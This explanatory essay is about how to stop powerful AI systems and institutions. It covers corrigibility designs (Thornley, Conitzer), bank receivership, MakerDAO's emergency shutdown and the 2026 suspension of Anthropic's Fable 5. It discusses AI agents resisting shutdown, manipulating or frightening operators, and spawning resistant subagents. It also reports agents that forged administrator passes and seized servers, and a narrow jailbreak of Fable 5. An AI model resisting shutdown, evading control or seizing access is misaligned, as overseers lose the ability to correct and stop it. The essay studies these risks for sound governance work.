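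The more an agent values future gains, the more it would give up to avoid being shut down. Suppose an agent would gain 1 unit at every future step if it kept running, and it values each step's gain at γ times the one before. Its future gains are worth γ / (1 − γ) units now. With γ at 0.5, the agent would give up at most 1 unit now to avoid a certain shutdown at the next step. With γ at 0.99, it would give up as much as 99. An agent built to plan decades ahead, like a futarchy with a long-term measure, therefore has far more reason to defend itself than one built to clear today's mailbox.

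Thorstad questions one of the assumptions, that the agent cares only about the consequences of its choice and not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. An agent that respected people's wishes would care whether it had disobeyed a request. Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train such respect, so he looks for something simpler to train.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

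Thornley proposes that developers train an agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent might prefer a two-hour run that produces ten reports to a two-hour run that produces five. But it would have no preference between a two-hour run and a three-hour run, however good or bad either was.

Unlike utility indifference, this lack of preference can persist when one option improves. A customer may pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still pick at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though she always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. Thornley wants the system to have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time before shutdown, however much either option improves, so that nobody has to make the two options exactly equal in value.

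He illustrates the effect with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can either allow a shutdown or resist, which would use resources that could have made one paperclip.

| | If the agent allows shutdown | If the agent resists |
|---|---|---|
| Short life | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 0 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Longer life | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |
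| Average | 1.2 paperclips | 1.8 paperclips |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives it more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether the run is short or long, so it allows shutdown. It will not give up any paperclips merely to make a longer run more likely.

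An agent like this could still block a shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. Several switches in different places would make this much less likely. The agent might also create helpers that resist shutdown. Thornley expects it to make them by copying itself, so they would share its preferences, but an inspector should still check that they have stopped too. The formal definition in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) covers whether both the system and any subagents have shut down.

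The main objection to Thornley's agent is that it would perform poorly. Thorstad describes an agent that collects coins and can press a button to get more time. Thornley's agent would choose at random between a short run and a long one, however many coins the extra time would bring. In a hospital, such an agent would not spend money on backup power to keep itself running, even if patients depended on it.

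Thornley's agent can still accept less now in return for more later, as long as it does not do so to change how long it runs. The hospital's staff could therefore buy the backup power themselves and leave the ordering to the agent. That seems a small drawback where people can look after the system, but a bigger one for a machine that has to survive alone, such as a deep-sea probe.

Whether developers can train this disposition into a frontier model is a separate question. The proposed method gives an agent less reward if it repeatedly chooses to run for the same length of time before shutdown, which teaches it to vary that length. Thornley reports that the method worked well in some simple learning agents. A frontier model faces a much wider range of situations in which it could behave differently.

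### Giving an AI system the goal of being turned off

Conitzer considers a design, based on earlier work by others, in which the system's first goal is to get itself shut down and its second is to do useful work if it can't. A weak system would fail at the first goal and do the useful work, while a dangerously capable one would switch itself off.

The designers would put the system inside two nested barriers, with a simple off-switch between them. They would make the outer barrier as strong as possible and keep the inner one weak on purpose, so that any worrying ability would be enough to get through it. For example, they could set up a web page that shuts the system down as soon as anyone visits it. If the system ever gained unrestricted access to the internet, visiting the page would be the quickest way to achieve its first goal.

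Under this design, the system gains by setting off the alarm, whereas most alarms have to detect a system that may be hiding. Developers could also add the design to other safety measures.

According to Conitzer, the design can guarantee safety only under assumptions that he accepts are strong. Any system with a dangerous ability must also be able to get through the inner barrier. Abilities must grow gradually enough for developers to test a system that can reach the switch before they build one that can do serious harm. The system must use the switch at once, and developers must then stop building stronger systems.

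The most important objection is that a system that can't reach its off switch may do harm to reach it. It might gather power to make its shutdown more certain, or manipulate people into helping. It could also learn that frightening its operators is the fastest way to get them to turn it off. Conitzer proposes making the approved route to shutdown easier than any harmful one, but that requires designers to foresee the harmful routes.

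A system might also spend its time looking for a way out instead of working. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) similarly describes agents that simply seek shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful. Conitzer thinks designers could make it worthwhile for the system to give up after a short attempt. But after years of reliable service, the hospital's agent might still find the way out and switch itself off in the middle of an emergency. He suggests using puzzles that a system either solves immediately or never solves.

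### How institutions resist

Institutions usually resist shutdown through lawyers, politicians and the people who depend on them. Much of this resistance is legitimate. A charity that challenges a closure order in court may be right, and a procedure that punished it for appealing would be open to abuse. An AI agent that disables its own off switch has no comparable justification.

An institution can gain from litigation even when it expects to lose. Suppose the pandemic fund holds 1% of national wealth and grows 2% a year faster than the economy. If its trustees appeal a closure order for ten years and spend 0.1% of the fund's assets on lawyers each year, its share of national wealth still rises to about 1.2%. The trustees gain much less from delay if the pause stays in force during the appeal and the fund cannot reinvest its income. The court then needs a deadline, because the same delay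 would also harm an innocent fund.

Lobbying changes the people or rules that a stop depends on. Purdue Pharma got regulators to weaken a warning, and a fund's trustees could try to get their auditor's budget cut or its powers moved to a friendlier agency. This may look like ordinary politics to an outsider.

An institution can also make itself too useful to close. In the earlier example, where a needless closure did 20 units of harm, closing the fund was justified once the chance of a breach passed 29%. If hospitals and laboratories come to depend on the fund so that a needless closure would do 200 units of harm, the threshold rises to 80%. This can happen without the trustees hiding anything or breaking any rule, and they may not intend it. OpenAI's staff protected Sam Altman in a similar way in 2023 when they threatened to quit, because the company was worth little without them.

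The Second Bank of the United States tried to use both its political influence and businesses' dependence on its credit to stay open. Its charter was due to expire in 1836, and its president, Nicholas Biddle, sought a renewal in 1832. The Bank had paid Daniel Webster, one of its leading supporters in the Senate, as its lawyer. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal and began moving the government's deposits elsewhere the following year. Biddle then cut lending sharply, partly to protect the Bank and partly to put pressure on Congress. The cuts hurt businesses but failed to save the charter.

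The expiry date helped Jackson a great deal. The Bank needed Congress and the president to renew its federal charter, so its opponents only had to block the renewal. If the charter had been permanent, the opponents would have needed Congress and the president to act, and the same lobbying might have saved the Bank.

Some designs for AI agents have institutional versions. Severance pay works like utility indifference, since staff who lose nothing when the fund closes have less reason to resist closure. It also has the same weakness, because staff will still resist if the severance is too small and have a reason to seek closure if it is too large. A charter could also copy Thornley's agent by forbidding the trustees to spend the fund's money on keeping the fund open. They could still answer the board's questions and defend themselves in court, but they could not pay for a campaign to renew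 the charter. An auditor can check whether trustees obey a spending ban much more easily than a developer can check an AI model's preferences.

Even if an AI system does not resist being shut down, its owner may. A company that earns billions from a model can appeal against a stop order, lobby for a weaker law, and point out to officials how many hospitals use its product. Corrigibility in the model does not prevent this, so the halting authority also needs a way to stop the model without the company's help, such as an order to the cloud provider that runs it.

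## Winding down an institution in an orderly way

When hospitals depend on a foundation, whoever closes it has to keep the hospitals supplied. In the earlier example, this dependence made closing the pandemic fund much harder to justify. A wind-down plan can remove much of that difficulty. If other funders have already agreed to take over the hospitals' grants, closing the fund does less damage, so the halting authority can act on weaker evidence.

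### What to settle in advance

Suppose a charity runs twelve clinics, has promised five years of research grants, and has begun paying for political campaigns outside its mandate. The campaigns can stop immediately. The research can wind down over several months, but the clinics cannot close while patients are mid-treatment. Each clinic therefore needs a successor with the licences, staff and money to run it, and the successor should agree in advance to take over.

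Somebody also has to control the charity's bank accounts as soon as the closure is ordered, because managers who expect to lose their jobs could move the money. Copies of the records should be stored safely before the managers hear of the closure, since investigators will want the accounts and the clinics' new operators will need the patients' files. Employees may start leaving as soon as they hear the news, so the plan should offer extra pay to those who stay until the handover. It should also set out which of the charity's promises come first if the money runs out, so that a supplier who knows that wages come first can ask for payment in advance.

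Some of these preparations conflict with secrecy. Successors need time to get ready, but each additional person who knows about a closure makes it more likely that someone will take money out early. Bank regulators have the most practice with this problem, because a bank's customers can withdraw their money within hours.

### How US regulators close a bank

A failing US bank goes through receivership instead of ordinary bankruptcy. The agency that supervises its charter closes it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The receiver takes control from the managers and owners and settles the bank's affairs. The FDIC also insures deposits, up to $250,000 per depositor in each category of account, as Mondaq's *FAQs About US Bank Failure* explains.

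Normally the FDIC must choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. It often sells the deposits and many of the assets to another bank on the day of the closure. If it has no buyer yet, it can run the business temporarily as a "bridge bank". The receiver uses what it recovers to pay its own expenses first, then depositors, other creditors and finally shareholders.

When a bank fails, customers can lose money above the insured limit. ABA Banking Journal's *Oklahoma bank closed by OCC* (2024) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, closed the First National Bank of Lindsay after finding false records. The FDIC made half of the uninsured money available, so a customer with $400,000 in one account could get $325,000, the insured $250,000 plus half of the remaining $150,000. The rest depended on what the bank's assets sold for. When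 a Georgia bank failed in May 2026 with about $27 million in deposits above the limit, the FDIC said only that it might pay those depositors later, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Community Bank and Trust* (2026).

The largest banks must also write a resolution plan, which describes how the FDIC could wind them down. According to a press release from the FDIC (2023), these plans aim to give depositors quick access to insured deposits, get a good return on the assets, and keep creditors' losses small.

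### Silicon Valley Bank's last days

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had filed such a plan and still met the top capital standard when it collapsed. *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Regional Bank Failures of 2023*, by Gruenberg (2024), then the FDIC's chairman, describes the run on the bank.

| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8 March | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on securities it has sold and a plan to raise $2 billion |
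| Thursday 9 March | Its shares fall 60%. Customers withdraw $42 billion and line up another $100 billion for the next day. The FDIC learns that the bank may fail |
| Friday 10 March | California's regulator closes the bank. The FDIC becomes receiver and moves the insured deposits to a new temporary bank |
| Sunday 12 March | New York's regulator closes Signature Bank. The federal government announces that it will protect all depositors at both banks |
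| Monday 13 March | The FDIC moves all of SVB's deposits and nearly all its assets to a bridge bank |
| Sunday 26 March | First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, agrees to take over the loans and nearly all the deposits |

The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) compares these events with the FDIC's own model timetable, which allowed about six months of heightened monitoring and then up to three months of final preparation. SVB's failure left no time for heightened monitoring and one day for final preparation.

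SVB filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022. The FDIC had suspended the requirement in 2018 while it reconsidered the rules, and without that suspension SVB would probably have filed in 2019. A review takes about four months, so the bank failed before the FDIC could send it any comments. FDIC officials said the plan did not list potential buyers for the whole bank or its parts, or explain how much cash the bank would need or how it would communicate in a crisis. The division that usually handles failed banks did not get access to the plan until 9 March.

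The FDIC's procedures gave a key role to an "executive lead", but some staff did not know who held the post or what that person could decide.

The FDIC's own preparations were more useful in this case than a long description of what might happen. A committee had already drafted standard legal documents for a bridge bank, and the FDIC Office of Inspector General credits those documents with letting the agency set up the bank promptly.

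SVB's depositors were repaid in full because the government used an exception for failures that threaten the whole financial system, not because of the plan. More than 90% of the deposits were uninsured, so under the ordinary rules many customers could have faced the same wait as those in Lindsay. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must each recommend the exception by a two-thirds majority, and the Treasury Secretary decides after consulting the president. These checks are sensible, but the exception still gives large depositors a reason to prefer a bank whose failure would endanger others.

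In the speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, Travis Hill (2025), who now heads the FDIC, prefers selling a failed bank over a weekend to putting it in a bridge bank. He compares a bridge bank to a "melting ice cube" because deposits and value drain away while it waits for a buyer. The receiverships of SVB, Signature and First Republic took on $273 billion of borrowing from the Federal Reserve, and the penalty interest alone cost about $1 billion. To sell a bank over a weekend, the FDIC has to give bidders good information quickly.

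In June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting by more than half the information that banks must supply in resolution plans, according to S&P Global. Under the proposal, banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets would no longer have to file a plan, according to Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes a proposed discount of 0.5 basis points on insurance premiums for banks that pass a test of how well they can fill an online "data room" for bidders. A bank that pays premiums on $200 billion would save about $10 million a year. Such a test would probably have revealed Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses sooner than its written plan did, but a bank excused from filing a plan might also skip a voluntary test.

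### MakerDAO's Emergency Shutdown

A receiver makes many decisions under pressure. MakerDAO, a project that ran a digital currency on the Ethereum blockchain, tried to make most of them in advance and write them into software.

The currency, called Dai, was meant to stay worth one dollar. A user created Dai by locking digital assets worth more than the Dai in a "vault" as collateral, and got the collateral back by repaying the Dai. Holders of a separate token, MKR, voted on the rules.

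MakerDAO's *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* describes two ways to trigger a shutdown. MKR holders could vote for it, or some of them could deposit 50,000 MKR, about 5% of all the tokens, in a program called the Emergency Shutdown Module, which immediately destroyed them. If each token was worth $1,000, the second method would have cost the depositors $50 million, which discouraged false alarms.

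*Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold* explains that the module existed so that a minority could stop the system. If attackers bought enough votes to steal the collateral, honest holders could shut the system down without outvoting them.

Once someone triggered the shutdown, the software stopped users from opening new vaults and blocked further changes to the rules. It then fixed a final price for each kind of collateral from the system's existing price feeds and cancelled each vault's debt against its collateral. Vault owners could withdraw any excess collateral immediately. After a waiting period that gave auctions time to finish, Dai holders could exchange their Dai for a share of the remaining collateral.

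Suppose two vaults each have a debt of 100 Dai. One holds $150 of collateral, and the other's has fallen to $80. The owner of the first vault takes out the extra $50, and the remaining $180 backs 200 Dai, so each Dai buys 90 cents' worth of collateral at the final prices. The last person to claim gets the same share as the first, so nobody gains by rushing the way SVB's customers did.

The software fixed how much collateral each Dai could claim, but not the collateral's later value. If its market price fell 20% during the waiting period, the 90 cents would become 72. Dai holders also bore the shortfall from the second vault, while the first vault's owner lost nothing. MakerDAO argued that owners would keep more collateral in their vaults if they knew they could recover the excess. That is a fair argument for protecting careful borrowers, but it left the risk with Dai holders, who may have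 thought they were holding dollars.

### What Sky did with the mechanism

The project later renamed itself Sky. Its developer documentation, *Emergency Shutdown*, describes a serious weakness in the module as a safeguard against a hostile majority. Depositors lost their tokens even if too few others joined in, and the majority could switch the module off when it saw deposits building up. A group that held 30,000 MKR and hoped for allies might therefore lose its tokens without triggering a shutdown.

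In May 2025, Sky (2025) proposed that its token holders disable the module by setting the number of tokens it requires to infinity. This was one of eleven changes in the first phase of a move from MKR to a new voting token, and voters had to accept or reject all eleven together. Sky now lists the module as deprecated. The proposal did not mention abolishing the other route to a shutdown, a vote of token holders.

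The same proposal added a tool for cancelling approved changes during the 48 hours before they take effect. Sky also has ready-made emergency actions, which the security firm ChainSecurity reviewed in its *Code Assessment of the DSS Emergency Spells Smart Contracts* (2025). These tools can deal with a software bug with much less disruption than closing the whole system. But token holders have to vote to use them, so they give a minority little protection when the majority is the danger. ChainSecurity noted the loss of the module when it reviewed the move to the new token, but it did not assess the economic consequences.

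An institution's charter could prevent a similar loss by requiring any change to the shutdown procedure to pass a separate vote, with a larger majority than ordinary business requires.

### Choosing between reform and closure

Closure is the right remedy only when milder ones are unlikely to work or would take too long.

| Measure | When it is a good choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the managers | A few people have misused a sound institution | Their successors have the same incentives |
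| Remove a power | One activity does the harm and the rest is useful | Somebody has to keep checking |
| Split the institution | Its size, or its mix of roles, is the danger | The parts may merge again |
| Close it | It evades milder measures, or its goal is harmful | Its useful work needs a new home |

Later mergers can undo the split of an institution. In 1984 the American telephone company AT&T gave up its local telephone business, which became seven regional companies. By the end of 2006, mergers had brought four of the seven back together under the AT&T name. A court or board that splits an institution should therefore restrict later mergers.

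United Fidelity, an Indiana bank, failed on 27 November 2026 after regulators had tried for three years to reform it. In October 2023 the OCC ordered it to correct weak oversight and other unsafe practices. Current's *Pedcor-owned United Fidelity Bank taking steps to address ‘unsafe or unsound practices’* (2024) reports that the bank then hired several senior officers, added an independent director, slowed its growth and raised about $100 million in capital.

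The bank's loans were in far worse condition than its reports suggested. At the end of June 2026 it classed only $16.7 million of loans as badly overdue or unlikely to be repaid in full. Three months later the figure was $2.16 billion, about 70% of all its lending. These numbers come from Freedom Bunker's *FDIC Shutters $6BN Indiana Lender In Biggest Bank Failure In Two Years* (2026), a reposted article that cites the bank's filings. In September the OCC took away many of the bank's powers. The bank could no longer make commercial loans or sell any asset worth more than $250,000 without permission, and it could not transfer assets to insiders at all.

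Ten weeks after the first of these restrictions, the OCC closed the bank and the FDIC sold it to First Citizens the same day. Customers could still write cheques and use their cards over the weekend, according to Mint's *US regulators shut Indiana-based United Fidelity Bank* (2026). First Citizens' bid included a discount of about $2.6 billion on the assets and left out some deposits placed through brokers, according to UA.News' *US regulator closes Indiana bank with $5.9B in assets*.

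United Fidelity Bank's closure was orderly for most customers but expensive for the insurance fund, whose expected loss is $1.83 billion, according to 10News' *United Fidelity Bank seized in biggest US bank failure since 2024*. An earlier closure might have cost less, but that depends on when the loans went bad, which the published figures don't show. One failure is also weak evidence of how often reform works, since banks that recover attract less attention.

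A rough rule can help an overseer decide whether to try reform first. Let *q* be the chance that reform works, R its cost, D the extra damage the institution does if reform fails, and C the cost of closing it. Closing at once costs C. Trying reform first costs R if it works and R + D + C if it doesn't, so reform is the better choice on average when

*q* > (R + D) / (C + D)

If R is 2, D is 10 and C is 20, reform is worth trying when its chance of success is above 40%. If the institution could use the delay to make itself almost impossible to stop, D might be 100, and the chance would have to exceed 85%. A good wind-down plan also gives an overseer less reason to attempt reform. If the plan reduces the loss from closure, C, from 20 to 8, with D at 10, the chance must exceed 67%.

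### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends an institution or a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. According to an article in Nonprofit Quarterly, American states once chartered corporations for no more than twenty years and could revoke the charters of those that did harm. The article argues for bringing back time limits by having shares pass gradually from investors to workers, customers and others. It does not test whether the old limits kept corporations under control.

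The Second Bank's expiring charter helped its opponents end it, but other cases are less encouraging. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set sixteen surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote on the provisions again, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until they lapsed in March 2020.

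An institution's authority can also expire without abruptly cutting off the people who depend on it. The Export-Import Bank, a US agency that finances exports, lost its authority to make new loans on 1 July 2015 because Congress had not renewed it. The bank went on managing its existing loans and guarantees, so its borrowers did not suddenly lose their financing. Congress restored the authority in December.

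A few cases suggest that a sunset clause should stop new activities first and leave time to honour existing commitments. Otherwise, legislators may feel they have to renew the institution to avoid chaos. The cases are too few to show how often sunset clauses end harmful institutions. A sunset clause is most useful where misuse would be hard to prove, because the institution expires without anyone having to prove it. But drafters have to include it at the start, while the institution is still too weak to object.

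### Closing the example fund

With a twenty-year charter, the pandemic fund would face five renewal votes before it reached its 1% cap in year 116. Between votes, the board could also try measures milder than closure. It could order the trustees to sell any chain of companies they had used to hide their influence, or replace the trustees if they had bribed an auditor. Closure would make sense if new trustees soon did the same things or if the fund kept evading the board's orders.

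Suppose the board closes the fund when it is worth $100 billion. On the first day, a court-appointed receiver takes over its bank accounts, records and votes in the companies it owns. She stops the payments to policy institutes and campaigns but keeps the disease-monitoring laboratories open. She sets aside $6 billion for grants the fund has already promised, $5 billion to run the laboratories until their new operators can pay for them, and $1 billion for staff and other closing costs. She could sell the remaining $88 billion of investments over four years, at $22 billion a year, to avoid depressing their price with a sudden sale.

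Deciding who gets the $88 billion is harder. A single new foundation would have nearly as much power as the old one. Ten smaller foundations would be safer only if different people ran them. The charter could also require each to spend its share within fifteen years. The money could instead go to the government, but officials would then profit from closing the fund. Whoever receives the money should therefore have no part in the decision to close the fund.

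## Preventing misuse of the shutdown power, and restarting

People other than those who would receive a closed institution's money might also want it stopped for bad reasons. Whoever can stop a powerful institution or AI system has power over its owners and everyone who relies on it, and can use that power without ordering a stop. For example, if a member of the pandemic fund's board hinted that her old university deserved a grant, the trustees would find it hard to refuse.

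Political abuse is the most familiar danger. Officials can use a power meant for safety to punish a critic or help a friend. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI because the security risks are real. He warns that trusting governments blindly could leave the technology with intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees".

A company can also exploit the shutdown power without controlling the officials who hold it, by sending them an alarming report about a competitor at the right moment. Officials without their own experts may find it safer to act on the report than to ignore it.

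An intruder might bypass the officials and trigger the switch directly. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people in charge. A criminal who broke into the shutdown system could instead turn off an AI tool when a hospital's security staff needed it to repel an attack. OpenAI's agents forged administrator passes in July, so a forged stop order is a realistic threat.

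Honest officials will make mistakes too. In the earlier pandemic fund example, 96% of single alarms were false. From outside, a mistake can look exactly like abuse, as happened when the US government acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI programs that look for risky requests. The classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

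Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness.

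The government learned of Amazon's report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone but kept its other models available.

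Just Security notes that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which let officials send a company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein says this was the first time it had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

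He considers the legal authority plausible but uncertain. Fable 5's users send requests to computers that Anthropic controls and never receive the model's weights. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software this way, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter required a licence for the models themselves without specifying which controlled items they might help someone produce.

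Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the process to Congress in July. He said that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, and that they did not review this one. S&P Global reports that he also said companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the president's June executive order. That route is voluntary, and Perez points out that the relevant section of the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models. Using such a power once can therefore lead companies to treat a voluntary scheme as compulsory.

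### What each side said about the evidence

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. In his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

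Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that the weaknesses the model found were minor and already known, and that it had seen no jailbreak that had led to harm. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible for now, so a rule requiring a model's withdrawal over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis.

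Anthropic published its test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) after two weeks of work with the government and Amazon. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code as Fable 5. If that is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did not take this ability away from attackers. However, these are the company's own tests, and the government has not published an assessment for comparison.

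The suspension also harmed security. Network defenders lost access to Mythos 5 at the same time as everyone else. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. British users lost access without warning because of another country's decision. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a risk to Britain's security and economy.

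The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

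### Abuse, capture or an honest mistake

Critics had reasons to suspect a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* describes this label as usually reserved for companies such as China's Huawei. A federal judge found that the labelling was probably unlawful retaliation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

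CEPA emphasises the corporate complaint, writing that officials reviewed and cleared the model before its release, then disabled it within 24 hours of hearing from another company. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now shut down an American AI model whenever anyone reports a weakness.

Some evidence also counts against both suspicions. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so it stood to lose money from the suspension. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", though he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Later in June, the government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, so its worries extended beyond one company it disliked.

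An honest overreaction seems at least as likely as a vendetta, but the procedure is seriously flawed because nobody outside the government can tell which it was. If the letter had given reasons, Anthropic could have tested them that weekend, and critics could have checked whether officials applied the same standard to OpenAI.

The case shows that a single department could make a company withdraw its newest models in one evening, under a law written for other purposes. It provides much less evidence about stopping a rogue system, because neither model had gone rogue. People had found a way to get unwanted answers out of Fable 5, but the model did not act on its own or resist being withdrawn. Anthropic also complied. A company that refused, or an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, would have been much harder to stop.

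### Who should have a licence to shut AI down

The public wants protection from dangerous AI. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. But Frazier and Klaassen argue that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off, and when using them is justified.

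The June order had all three defects. Commerce acted alone, a ban on foreigners ended up excluding Americans, and no published standard specified how bad a jailbreak had to be to justify an order. Adam Thierer objects more broadly in Reason that a government kill switch is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He gives no figures, and one disputed case is not enough to establish how likely misuse is.

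The strongest argument against requiring more procedure is that procedure takes time, which an emergency may not allow. A rule requiring two days of hearings before any shutdown would have been useless against OpenAI's agents, which took over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* adds that compensation and insurance work only for harm that someone can pay for afterwards. Nobody can compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the authority to halt an activity has to exist beforehand.

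This is a good argument for letting officials stop a system before anyone reviews the decision, but it doesn't justify having no review afterwards, since a judge can examine the evidence while the system is paused. It also doesn't excuse a letter without reasons. If Sacks is right that officials had already asked Anthropic to fix the problem, the officials had time to describe it in the letter.

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks both a trusted process for evaluating frontier models and proportionate remedies when it finds a fault. Under his proposal, officials could respond to a narrow jailbreak by ordering the company to block the technique within a few days. They could suspend the model only if the company failed to do so.

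Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A score on the first point would have helped in June, because the main dispute was about what Fable 5 added beyond other models. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and companies that would face a stop order should not have the final say on what justifies one.

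### How many people should have to approve a stop

In TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, the consultant Ryoji Morii describes the main trade-off. If too few people hold the shutdown power, they can abuse it, but if too many hold it, it becomes useless when it is needed. Requiring several officials to approve an order also makes it harder for an intruder with one stolen password to trigger a shutdown.

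Suppose officials receive 100 requests to close an AI system, and 10 are justified. Each official independently approves 90% of the justified requests and 10% of the others. If *n* officials must all approve, a justified request succeeds with probability 0.9^*n* and an unjustified one with probability 0.1^*n*. As in the earlier examples, a missed danger counts as a loss of 50 units and a needless closure as a loss of 20.

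| Approvals needed | Dangers missed | Needless closures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 9.0 | 230 |
| Two | 1.9 | 0.9 | 113 |
| Three | 2.7 | 0.1 | 137 |

Requiring a second approval is worthwhile here because it prevents nine out of ten needless closures, even though it nearly doubles the number of missed dangers. Requiring a third does more harm than good, because it prevents less than one more needless closure and leads to almost one more missed danger.

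The answer changes if the order is only a pause and a needless pause does 1 unit of harm. Assuming a pause prevents as much harm as a closure, the total harm is 59 units with one approval and 96 with two, so a single official should be able to order a pause. This also saves time, because one official can pause a system at three in the morning without waiting for a second, who has to agree before the pause becomes a closure.

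Extra approvals add little protection if the officials who give them all answer to the same person. A Defense Department review of the June letter would have added an approval, but Hegseth's reaction suggests he would have given it. A better second approver would be someone the president cannot dismiss, such as a judge. Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* notes that the decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* rules out one popular alternative, a federal agency independent of the president.

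### Short orders, written reasons and court review

An order that expires limits the damage from abuse and error. If the June order had expired after seven days unless a court extended it, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence by 19 June or let the models return. US courts already put time limits on their own emergency orders. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge finds good reason to extend it or the other side consents.

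A company may stall until a shutdown order runs out. The rules could pause the order's time limit while the company withholds records that investigators need. They should also require fresh evidence for each extension, because otherwise officials could make a seven-day order permanent by repeating their original claim.

An official could write the reasons in perhaps an hour, using a single page to state what happened, who reported it, which milder steps would not be enough, and what the company must do to end the stop. Stating what the company must do prevents officials from inventing new demands once the company is at a disadvantage. Some reasons would help attackers if published, so the company and the court could receive the full version and the public a summary. Secrecy was a weak excuse in June if, as Anthropic says, the technique amounted to asking the model to fix some code.

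A court has little to review if officials give no reasons for a decision. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* describes export control as the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules that let companies challenge an agency in court, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

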